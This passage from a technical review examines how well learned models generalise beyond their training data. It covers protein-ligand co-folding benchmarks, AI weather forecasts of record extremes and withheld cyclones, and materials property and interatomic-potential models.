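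Another objection is that the test may reflect the models' inputs more than what they have learned. Masters and colleagues point out that a database search with the altered sequence will very likely return the same alignment and templates as before. The altered sequence is then only a small part of an input that otherwise still describes a natural family of proteins that binds ATP. If the alignment were the whole explanation, models that rely on it less should respond more to the changes. Morehead and Cheng (2024) found that AlphaFold 3 depends more on alignments than Chai-1 and Boltz-1 do. Yet Chai-1 hardly moved the ATP in the glycine test, and both Chai-1 and Boltz-1 kept MEK1's inhibitor in place, so the alignment is probably only part of the reason.

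Changing the ligand instead of the protein avoids this objection, because the alignment is then correct. Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negative phosphates with positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. With one such group, none of the four models changed the molecule's position much. With three, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 placed it partly outside the site, while the other two barely changed its position. In the simulations, none of these molecules took up ATP's pose.

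The models responded more to changes in a sugar. Masters and colleagues added small carbon groups to glucose bound to an enzyme, blocking its hydrogen bonds one at a time. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of the pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first addition. Masters and colleagues describe this as the expected response, but their own simulation gave a binding probability of 0.81 after the first addition and 0.06 after the second. The models therefore react to chemistry to some extent, but not reliably at the right point.

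These experiments suggest that AlphaFold 3 can predict an accurate pose without working it out from the forces between atoms. They do not show how often the models fail on real drug targets, which rarely lose their whole binding site at once.

### CASP16 and the Mac1 test

The best results for co-folding models come from large sets of real drug candidates. For CASP16, companies supplied unpublished structures from their drug programmes, and Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) scored predictions for 229 of them in *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*. The best competing group averaged 0.69 on LDDT-PLI, while AlphaFold 3 averaged 0.80 with almost no human input.

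Gilson and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 after the contest, so its result was not blind, though they checked that it had not trained on data unavailable to the participants. The contestants could not have used it, because the public version at the time accepted only a small set of ligands. On one protein, the coronavirus main protease, AlphaFold 3 scored 0.63, below the best group's 0.72, because it returned no prediction for four ligands that form a chemical bond with the protein, and each counted as zero. Without those four, its average is about 0.79.

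These targets were fairly familiar. Of the 229 ligands, 189 bind a single enzyme, autotaxin, and public databases already held many structures of the main proteins. The leading groups all used known complexes as templates, and Gilson and colleagues say that AlphaFold 3's success may also reflect how well the databases cover these proteins. *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* reports similar results from a separate blind contest on antiviral drugs. Several co-folding entries had success rates above 80 percent, but a simple method that fitted each new molecule to known ligands reached about 70 percent.

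The CASP16 target WDR55 is a human protein with no previously known binding site, and its complex had a similarity of zero to everything in the public archive. The contestants' average result on it was among the worst for any target, yet AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand to within 0.48 Å. Škrinjar and colleagues also show a correct AlphaFold 3 prediction from the group of complexes least similar to the training data. The model can therefore succeed without a close precedent, at least occasionally, which would be hard to explain if it only copied training poses.

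Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, using Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein that researchers are studying as a drug target. They had determined 551 structures of Mac1 with different ligands and kept them out of the public databases, and 489 of these were clear enough for scoring. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70 percent of the ligands within 2 Å, and Boltz-2, a newer version of Boltz, placed 53 percent. The docking program DOCK3.7, working from a single measured structure of the protein, placed 40 percent.

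AlphaFold 3's accuracy hardly depended on how chemically similar the ligands were to earlier ones, and Kim and colleagues conclude that it can place ligands unlike those in its training data. That seems right if "unlike" refers to the molecules' fragments. However, most of the ligands belonged to four chemical groups, and the public databases already held up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 ligands, many of them small fragments bound in the same pocket. Many of the new complexes would probably count as familiar on the Runs N' Poses measure, which takes account of the pocket and the pose. The test is realistic for a chemist improving a series of related molecules, but it is weak evidence of how well the model works on new proteins.

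Mac1 sometimes changes shape when a ligand binds, and the models mostly failed to predict these changes. In 19 of the structures a piece of the backbone had flipped, and in 20 others a loop had swung open by about 8 Å. AlphaFold 3 predicted four of the flips and none of the open loops, yet it often placed the ligand correctly. In their reply to reviewers, Kim and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on a few familiar contacts instead of modelling the physics of the whole complex, an interpretation they call "somewhat unsettling". The preprint *Assessing State-Specific Accuracy of Cofolding Models for Kinases and GPCRs* likewise found that four models often placed the ligand well without recovering the protein's overall state.

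### Which molecules bind, and how strongly?

In the pose tests, every ligand was known to bind. Earlier in drug discovery, chemists have a long list of candidates and want to know which ones bind.

Kim and colleagues tested this on three other proteins, using molecules that a docking program had picked from huge virtual libraries and that chemists had then made and measured. The table gives each method's area under the curve (AUC), the percentage chance that it ranks a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50.

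| Protein | Molecules tested | DOCK3.7 | AlphaFold 3 | Boltz-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ2 receptor | 506 | 79 | 56 | 84 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 1,293 | 77 | 61 | 68 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | about 71 | 46 | about 71 |

Docking beat AlphaFold 3 on all three, although its Mac1 poses were less accurate. It also runs about ten thousand times faster. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the ranking used AlphaFold 3's confidence score for the pose, which its developers did not design to predict binding. Boltz-2, which has a separate component for predicting binding strength, did about as well as docking overall.

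Docking was also used to choose the molecules. Kim and colleagues say this arguably gives docking an advantage, but it could also work against docking, since many of the non-binders were included only because docking had wrongly scored them well. A fairer test would need molecules that no method had selected.

Predictions of binding strength in CASP16 were also poor. The best group's rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.39, meaning they put about 70 percent of pairs of molecules in the right order. Gilson and colleagues estimate that measurement errors would limit even a perfect method to 0.73, or about 86 percent of pairs. Ranking the molecules by weight, heaviest first, did almost as well as the best group. Accuracy did not improve when the organisers released the measured structures and asked for new predictions, so lacking the pose was apparently not what limited the methods. In *Generalization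 Beyond Benchmarks*, Kopko, Graber and colleagues (2025) tested learned scoring functions for protein-ligand binding on unseen proteins and found that common benchmarks do not reflect the difficulty of generalising to such proteins.

### Receptors from unseen families

G protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs) are cell-membrane proteins that pass signals into the cell, and many drugs act on them. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (Zhang, Friesner and colleagues, 2026) tested Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1 with added physical constraints, on 253 human GPCR complexes from 74 families. None of these had a published structure before Boltz-1's training cut-off.

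The model predicted the part of each receptor that crosses the membrane with an average error of 1.44 Å. This was expected, because all GPCRs share the same basic fold and the training data included hundreds of others. The predicted ligand poses were much less accurate, with a median error of 3.45 Å. Only 37 percent of the top-ranked poses were within 2.5 Å, a looser limit than the 2 Å used for PoseBusters. Taking the best of five poses raised the figure to 45 percent.

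One common mistake was to put the ligand in the receptor's main pocket when it binds elsewhere. The researchers also suspected that the model was predicting receptors in their inactive form, although most of the ligands activate them, so they reran 201 cases with the partner protein that attaches to an active receptor. The predicted receptor structures improved, but the ligand poses did not.

Physical methods could correct some of the errors. In 84 cases the model found roughly the right pocket, but none of its five poses was close enough. Docking the ligand again, and letting the protein adjust where necessary, produced a good pose among the top five in 45 of these cases. Three of the four researchers work only at Schrödinger, which sells the docking software. The researchers knew the correct poses when they counted these successes, so a chemist without that knowledge would still have to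 decide which of the five poses to trust.

The GPCR study, Gilson and colleagues (for AlphaFold 3), and Kim and colleagues all found no clear link between accuracy and similarity to the training data. These findings seem to contradict Runs N' Poses, probably partly because the GPCR and Mac1 studies compared sequences or ligands separately, which can miss cases where both the pocket and the ligand's pose resemble the training data. That does not explain the CASP16 result, where Gilson and colleagues used nearly the same measure as Škrinjar and colleagues. But one enzyme dominated the CASP16 set, and apart from WDR55, the set had no targets with a similarity below about 30.

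Runs N' Poses is the better evidence for an overall trend because it covers far more kinds of complex. The trend also held when Škrinjar and colleagues kept only one complex from each of 789 groups of similar ones. The other three studies give reason not to judge a single prediction by similarity. Boltz-1x was sometimes very accurate when both the receptor and the ligand were unfamiliar, and sometimes poor when both were familiar.

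### Does more data help with new cases?

Adding training structures can raise a model's average score either by making the model better at unfamiliar complexes or by making fewer complexes unfamiliar to it. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 percent of familiar complexes and 25 percent of unfamiliar ones, and half of the complexes a company wants to predict are familiar. The model's overall success rate is 52.5 percent. If new training data make 70 percent of the company's complexes familiar, the rate rises to 63.5 percent, even though the model is no better at unfamiliar ones.

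Boltz-2 seems to have improved on Boltz-1 mostly because more complexes resemble its training data. Its developers moved the training cut-off from September 2021 to June 2023, which added more than 25,000 entries from the public archive. Škrinjar and colleagues compared the two models on structures released after the later date, measuring how similar each complex was to each model's own training data. More of the complexes resembled Boltz-2's training data, but at a given level of similarity Boltz-2 was not discernibly better than Boltz-1.

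The GPCR study had a similar result. Boltz-2 was more accurate than Boltz-1x overall, but the gains were mostly in the 73 complexes that had entered Boltz-2's training data. The two models did not differ significantly on the other 180 ($p=0.13$). Neither result rules out a small improvement on unfamiliar cases, particularly since the archive has few structures from after 2023 that are unlike earlier ones.

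A much larger increase in training data might have a different effect. Škrinjar and colleagues compare the problem with protein folding, where AlphaFold 2 could learn from patterns in billions of sequences as well as from measured structures. Co-folding models have no comparable source of information about ligands. In *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, Walters says developers are turning to artificial examples generated with physical methods and to the thousands of structures that drug companies keep private.

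Members of the AI Structural Biology Network, led by the company Apheris, train OpenFold3, an openly developed co-folding model, on private structures that stay inside each company. Even if this only widened the range of proteins and molecules the model covers, it could be valuable to the members, because a company's next molecule often resembles its previous ones. It would be less useful to a laboratory working on a protein that no member had studied.

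Testing whether such a model generalises better would require repeating the Boltz-2 comparison with the test complexes grouped by their similarity to all of the training data, including the private structures. Outsiders cannot do this because they cannot see those structures. A complex that looks new compared with the public archive may closely match one in a company's files, and a correct prediction for it would then look like generalisation. The companies could calculate the similarity scores themselves and publish only those, which would reveal little about the structures.

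Adding physics to these models has so far made their predicted poses more plausible, but not more often correct. Across the four models in Runs N' Poses, 23 percent of predictions had the ligand too close to the protein, and 16 percent contained a mirror-image version of part of the molecule. Boltz-1x, which steers the final steps of a prediction with simple physical rules, fixed most of these errors. Its success rate was the same as Boltz-1's, and both fell in the same way as similarity to the training data decreased.

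## Can learned weather models forecast events more extreme than any in their records?

Weather is an unusually clear test of how well learned models predict new cases. Researchers can compare the models' forecasts with those of strong physics-based models, check them against new observations every day, and withhold the most extreme events from training.

The rival is the numerical weather model, which divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for its motion, step by step. A leading example is the Integrated Forecasting System of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A learned weather model replaces the equations with a neural network $M$ that takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, $x(t)$, and returns the state a few hours later:

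$$x(t+\Delta t)=M(x(t),\theta).$$

Training adjusts a weather model's parameters $\theta$ until its output matches what happened next in past weather. FourCastNet, an early learned model from NVIDIA, predicts six hours ahead, so it makes a five-day forecast by running 20 times, with each output becoming the next input. Learned models are often more accurate on average than numerical models, and tens of thousands of times faster.

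Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model, and usually on its data from 1979 onwards. They also usually start their forecasts from a state estimated with the help of a physical model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review, therefore argues that learned models shift the need for physical modelling without removing it.

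### Early evidence of learned physics

A network trained on four decades of weather could have learned how the atmosphere behaves or only which patterns tend to follow which. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) gave the learned model Pangu-Weather a steady, time-averaged atmosphere, unlike its training data, and added local disturbances. The model responded realistically in all four experiments. In one, a constant source of heat in the tropics produced the response that classical theory predicts, along with large waves that spread towards higher latitudes.

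*Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues, 2024) tested learned models under a different climate and found that their short-term forecasts remained fairly accurate. Longer runs are less reliable. *WIND* (2026) cites the study as evidence that a learned model started in a warmer state drifts back towards the climate of its training data.

These results gave reason to hope that a model could learn the physics of storms from weak examples and apply it to strong ones, although the disturbances in Hakim and Masanam's tests were unusual but not extreme.

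### Withholding the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a learned model can forecast gray swans, events that are physically possible but absent from the historical record. They created artificial gray swans by deleting strong cyclones from FourCastNet's 1979–2015 training data. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa), where lower pressure means a stronger storm.

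| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | All samples with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, a quarter of the data |
| Random | The same number of samples, chosen at random from those without strong cyclones |
| No Pacific cyclones | Samples with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
| No Atlantic cyclones | Samples with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

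The 988 hPa limit is roughly Category 3 on the five-step hurricane scale. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each set, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. They ran each forecast from 51 slightly different starting states.

Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in a day in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on the full or random set showed its pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days, which would have suggested a moderate hurricane.

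The other storms followed the same pattern. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted some strengthening on the first day, but it slowed sharply as the pressure approached 988 hPa. If a storm was already below that pressure when the forecast began, they predicted it would weaken. The networks trained on the random set did about as well as those trained on everything, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause. All three groups also predicted storm tracks and ordinary global weather about equally well, so the usual average scores would not have revealed the problem.

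The way the researchers removed the storms may have made the failure worse. They also had to delete the two samples before each strong one, so the remaining data contained many storms that approached 988 hPa and none that crossed it. A network trained on those data would correctly learn that such storms stop strengthening. A real historical record has no sharp cut-off, because storms become gradually rarer as strength increases. The experiment is still good evidence that FourCastNet did not generalise from weak cyclones to strong ones, but the size of the error may not be the same for a model trained on a real record.

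The results were much better when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only one ocean. Networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones predicted strengthening for every test storm there, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, these networks did about as well as networks trained on the full dataset. Results for the Atlantic were similar. The team found this surprising because the inputs implicitly contain location, so a network could have tied what it learned about cyclones to one region.

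Seeing low pressures in training was not enough for FourCastNet to forecast strong tropical cyclones, however. The training set without these cyclones still contained plenty of storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water. FourCastNet could therefore forecast a familiar kind of storm in a new place, but not one that reached a familiar pressure by a different mechanism.

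The learned model GraphCast predicted Dubai's record rainfall in 2024 well, but possibly because similar events had occurred in other regions during its training period. Learned models can also struggle with storms that behave unusually, even when their intensity is not a record. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than numerical models overall, but did worse on the few storms that turned abruptly.

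### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

The cyclone experiment covered one fairly old model and one kind of event. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied naturally occurring record-breaking events over all land except Antarctica. They compared the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast.

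Each grid cell had a separate record for each calendar month, based on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. A heat record in 2020 was any temperature above the highest value for that place and month in those 39 years. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, though one heatwave could break records in many neighbouring cells at once.

The learned models were mostly more accurate than HRES over all the weather of 2020, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at almost every lead time (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts). The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if each forecast had a soft cap near the most extreme value in training. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have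 a structural problem with extrapolation.

Several groups disputed this in 2026, because even a perfect forecast can show the same pattern. The three learned models give a single value. Training a model to minimise squared error pushes that value towards the mean of the possible outcomes, and training it to minimise absolute error pushes it towards their median. Suppose the temperature's departure from normal is $Y=m+\varepsilon$, where $m$ is the predictable part and $\varepsilon$ is unpredictable. If both are normally distributed around zero and independent, with variances $\sigma_m^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the best forecast by either measure is $m$, and its average error on days when $Y$ turns out to be $y$ is

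$$\mathbb{E}[m-Y\mid Y=y]=-\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,y.$$

With standard deviations of 4 °C and 2 °C, the fraction is 0.2. The perfect forecast is then 2 °C too low on average when the day is 10 °C hotter than normal, and 3 °C too low when it is 15 °C hotter. The error grows linearly even though the forecast is perfect, because choosing days by their outcome favours those on which the unpredictable part was large. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument against interpreting the growing errors as a limit on extrapolation.

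However, the argument does not explain why HRES did better. If each HRES forecast were a random draw from the same correct distribution, its forecasts on those days would be just as low on average, and its typical error would be larger. HRES may have done better partly because it predicts extremes more readily. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found that learned models mostly missed records while HRES mostly raised false alarms. A score that covers only the days when a record was broken ignores those false alarms. The lead author of the original study is also an author of the 2026 paper.

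Biegert and colleagues found that HRES tended to do better than the learned models when they scored only observed records, but the learned models generally did better on scores that covered all days and emphasised extremes. Those scores are not neutral either, since one penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, which favours cautious forecasts.

Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by also comparing forecasts on cases where the forecasts themselves exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, the ranking for temperature depended on which data they treated as the truth. On heat and cold records, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES when judged against ERA5, but larger errors when judged against the operational analysis, ECMWF's estimate of the weather at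 the start of each forecast. HRES was more accurate on observed wind records whichever reference they used.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that describe a range of possible outcomes. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the old record, the predicted probability of a new record is 20 percent. Newer learned models produce ensembles directly, and ECMWF has long run its physical model as an ensemble.

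*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two probabilistic models from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physical ensemble on forecasts for 2022. It uses the Brier score, the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $o$ is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it did not. The score penalises both misses and false alarms, and a forecaster cannot improve the expected score by exaggerating. Three days ahead, GenCast's score for heat records was 21 percent better than the physical ensemble's, and WeatherNext 2's was 24 percent better.

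Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, depending on the lead time. For WeatherNext 2, the share was 9 to 17 percent. A simple statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's share to 9 to 16 percent, so a correctable bias caused many of its misses. The learned models still had better Brier scores than the corrected ensemble.

These results also depended on the choice of reference data. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The learned models' advantage was clear against the operational analysis and inconsistent against ERA5. The learned models also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which neither model had trained on directly. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for station records was 10 percent better than the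 physical ensemble's at three days and 19 percent better at three and a half days.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind, also in 2022, and pushed the threshold progressively further beyond the old record. Their main score compares the forecast with the outcome only above a threshold $u$:

$$\int_u^\infty\bigl[F(z)-\mathbf 1\{x\le z\}\bigr]^2\,dz,$$

where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $z$, $x$ is the actual value, and the indicator $\mathbf 1\{x\le z\}$ is 1 if $x\le z$ and 0 otherwise. For cold, the integral covers values below the threshold. Two days ahead and judged against ERA5, the learned models beat the physical ensemble by 18 to 34 percent at the heat record itself. The margin rose to 55 to 62 percent at a threshold two standard deviations hotter, measured by how much each month's maximum varies between years.

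This result is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it appears, because only 28 cases of heat passed the higher threshold, and some probably belonged to the same heatwave. The physical ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the learned models did better mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error over the full range of temperatures was 18 percent larger than the physical ensemble's.

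The results for cold are better evidence of prediction beyond the record. On the 203 cases that passed the equivalent threshold for cold, WeatherNext 2's average tail score was about half the physical ensemble's (lower is better). The results for wind were mixed. Of the four learned models, three beat the physical ensemble at the old record, but two of those three lost their advantage at higher thresholds and longer lead times. The fourth was worse than the physical ensemble throughout.

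Based on one year of evidence, the gap that Zhang and colleagues reported for record heat and cold seems to have closed. This does not contradict the cyclone experiment. A record for London in July may be an ordinary temperature in Madrid, and a globally trained model can learn from both places. Many local records may therefore be more like the cyclones withheld from one ocean than those withheld from all of them. None of these comparisons retrained a model with the most extreme heat removed everywhere, which would be closer to withholding cyclones from every ocean.

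Newer models also forecast cyclones better, though intensity forecasts have improved less than location forecasts. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025. On TCBench, another benchmark they cite, an American physical ensemble outperformed the learned ensembles tested, so the result may depend on the models and the season.

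FGN and GenCast still underestimated peak winds, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10 percent of the reference. This bias may come from the ERA5 training data, which also underestimates peak winds. Both models reproduced the tendency of winds to strengthen as pressure falls, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis. This is encouraging, but both models had strong cyclones in their training data.

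### Combining learning with physics

Hybrid models keep some physical equations and learn the rest. NeuralGCM, for example, combines a solver for the large-scale motion of the atmosphere with learned components for processes such as cloud formation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such models could extrapolate better because the equations still apply outside the range of past weather. But the learned components might still fail there, and Sun and colleagues warn against assuming an improvement that nobody has demonstrated.

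Sun and colleagues' own results give some reason for caution about adding physical constraints. In a tropical cyclone above the layer of air near the ground, the inward push of the pressure difference roughly balances the outward effects of rotation:

$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV.$$

Here $g$ is gravity, $Z$ the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the centre, $V$ the wind speed around it and $f$ a measure of the Earth's rotation. FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the centre, by about the same amount whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. The violation therefore does not explain why only the networks trained without strong cyclones failed, and enforcing the balance might not help.

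Physical models can also create the missing examples. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) uses a fast learned model to guide a physical climate model towards rare extremes. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly changed the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the resulting simulation, it turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Adding such storms to the training data could give learned models examples of some unprecedented events, provided that the simulated storms behave like real ones.

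The 2026 comparisons do not show whether hybrids predict surface records or cyclones better than purely learned models. NeuralGCM does not output the temperature near the ground, so Wessel and colleagues evaluated it on temperatures higher in the atmosphere. Its available forecasts have a grid spacing of 1.5 degrees, about 170 km at the equator, which is too coarse to show the core of a cyclone. Retraining NeuralGCM without the most extreme heatwaves would be a more practical test of whether its physical equations help.

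## Do models of materials and cells beat simple methods on new cases?

Materials scientists often withhold a whole class of cases from training and then test the model on it, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet and cyclones. They usually run an older, simpler method on the same task, which shows how much the deep network adds.

### Leaving out an element or a structure type

A crystal is a pattern of atoms that repeats in space. In a leave-one-element-out test, researchers remove every material that contains one element, such as magnesium, train a model on the rest and use it to predict the properties of the removed materials. In a leave-one-structure-type-out test, they instead remove every crystal with one type of atomic arrangement, such as cubic symmetry.

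Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 such tests on three databases of 76,000 to about a million materials. Some tests left out a whole row or column of the periodic table. The main quantity was formation energy, the energy change when a material forms from its pure elements. The correct answers came from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation, not from a laboratory. They scored the predictions $\hat y_i$ against the answers $y_i$, whose average is $\bar y$, with

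$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the test set's average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Most of the tests were easy. On the Materials Project database, the graph neural network ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85 percent of the leave-one-element-out tests. XGBoost, a much simpler method that sums the predictions of many decision trees, did so in 68 percent of them. Tests on withheld structure types were easier still, and ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on every withheld space group, or symmetry class.

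The structural tests were easy because symmetry is a poor measure of novelty. If a cubic crystal stretches slightly along one axis, it is no longer cubic, but its atoms have barely moved. Removing all the cubic crystals from the training set therefore leaves many near-copies behind.

Differences in the inputs explain the results for withheld elements. ALIGNN and XGBoost receive each element as a list of attributes, such as its position in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons, so a withheld element usually has values similar to those of other elements. LLM-Prop, a language model given a text description of each crystal, treats the element's name as just another word. It was fairly accurate on a random split but did worst in most of the leave-one-element-out tests, probably because the names do not show which elements are alike. With suitable attributes, even a small dataset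 can be enough to predict results for a new element. On about 1,200 structures made only of the six metals from chromium to copper, XGBoost scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on the withheld metal, against 0.93 on a random split.

Li and colleagues checked this explanation by compressing each model's representation of the materials to a two-dimensional map and measuring how densely the training data covered each test case. When they withheld one database's magnesium compounds from training, 76 percent of those compounds still fell in well-covered regions. When they withheld the oxygen compounds, 87 percent fell outside well-covered regions. ALIGNN's $R^2$ was close to 0 on those compounds and above 0.9 on the remaining oxygen compounds. When models were trained on materials with fewer elements, 92 percent of the materials with five or more elements were in well-covered regions. Earlier work had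 presented accuracy on these materials as an ability that emerges in large models.

The map is a crude guide because reducing many dimensions to two distorts distances, the researchers chose the density threshold themselves, and density did not closely track the error for individual materials. But the researchers built the map without using the test answers, so the link between coverage and accuracy is real.

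The hard tests were mostly those that withheld compounds of hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen from training, and on these more training data could increase the error. When Li and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 materials to a million, ALIGNN's error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold, although its error on ordinary test cases kept falling. The model trained on the smaller set made errors centred on zero, whereas the one trained on the larger set consistently overestimated the formation energy. Longer training had a similar effect on XGBoost, whose error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds and then rose. More data did reduce error on materials with five or more elements.

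Part of the harm might be avoidable, since the researchers tuned the models for ordinary accuracy and used the same settings in every test. Deep learning still had little advantage on cases that were really new. A random forest, another simple method, based on decision trees, ranked first or second on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, although it was the least accurate of the five models on most of the random splits.

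The errors on the hard cases were also partly systematic. ALIGNN's predictions for withheld oxygen compounds were too high, but their correlation with the correct values was 0.9 (0.7 for hydrogen compounds). A chemist could still use these predictions to rank candidates, and a linear correction fitted to a few correct values would remove much of the error.

### Forces that are too weak

A similar regular error affects machine-learned interatomic potentials, which are models that predict the forces between atoms. Physicists use them to simulate how a material melts, cracks or conducts ions. A potential takes the positions of the atoms and returns the total energy $E$, and the force on atom $i$ at position $\vec r_i$ follows from how the energy changes as that atom moves:

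$$E=\sum_i E_i,\qquad \vec f_i=-\frac{\partial E}{\partial \vec r_i}.$$

Density functional theory (DFT) can calculate the forces on atoms but is far slower than a trained potential. Several groups have therefore trained universal potentials, meant for any combination of elements, on stored DFT results. Until recently, most of those results came from relaxations, in which a program moves the atoms of a crystal step by step to the arrangement with the lowest energy. Forces are small during relaxations but larger at surfaces, around missing atoms and along the path of an ion squeezing between its neighbours. The training data contained few of these high-force arrangements.

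Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, tested three potentials (M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0) on new cases. All three tended to underestimate energies and forces. They also underestimated the highest vibration frequency in more than 90 percent of 229 materials and most of the energy barriers for magnesium ions along 470 paths. Deng and colleagues call this softening, because the simulated material behaves as if its bonds were too weak.

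A spring shows why the error can be so regular. Its energy is $\tfrac12kx^2$ at displacement $x$, and its force is $-kx$. If a model's value of $k$ is 14 percent too small, the force it predicts is 14 percent too weak at every displacement. The absolute error is small near $x=0$, where the training data lie, and large far away, but multiplying the force by a single number would correct it everywhere.

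Deng and colleagues measured softening by plotting predicted forces against DFT forces and fitting a straight line. A slope of 1 means no softening. They tested 1,000 compounds in high-energy arrangements taken from simulations at 1,000 kelvin. For each of the three potentials, the slope was below 1 in more than 90 percent of the compounds.

They then tried the repair on a compound of lithium, boron, phosphorus and oxygen, for which CHGNet's slope was 0.859. They kept the network's parameters fixed and fitted a single multiplier $c$ for the energy and every force, so that $E^{\text{corr}}=cE$. Fitting $c$ to one additional atomic arrangement, labelled with DFT, raised the slope to 0.965 and reduced the average force error from 0.190 to 0.166 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å). Adjusting all the parameters with ten arrangements reduced the error to 0.125 eV/Å.

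The single multiplier therefore removed most of the softening but only about an eighth of the total error, and Deng and colleagues estimate a typical reduction of about 15 percent for the 1,000 compounds. The abstract of the journal version, *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, no longer includes the claim that a single data point can fix the problem, only that such errors "can therefore be efficiently corrected". The additional arrangements also came from the same compound as the test cases, so someone studying another compound would need at least one new DFT calculation, though that takes little computation compared with training a potential from scratch.

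This kind of out-of-distribution failure is more hopeful than the ones in drug binding, because very few labelled cases from the target distribution may be enough to correct the error if it has a simple form. The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation don't rule this out, since they apply to methods that have no such labels. Researchers would still have to obtain the labels and check that the error has a simple form.

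Retraining on new data works better for some models than others. *Cross-Geometry Transferability Assessment of Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) tested two potentials, MACE and ORB, on surface energies. Additional training cut MACE's average error from 16 percent to 3 percent, about the same as a model trained from scratch on the new data. It cut ORB's error from 66 percent to 6 percent, but training from scratch gave 1.4 percent. Some of the test surfaces resembled ones in the new training data, so these figures do not show how well either training method works on unfamiliar surfaces.

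### Potentials in 2026

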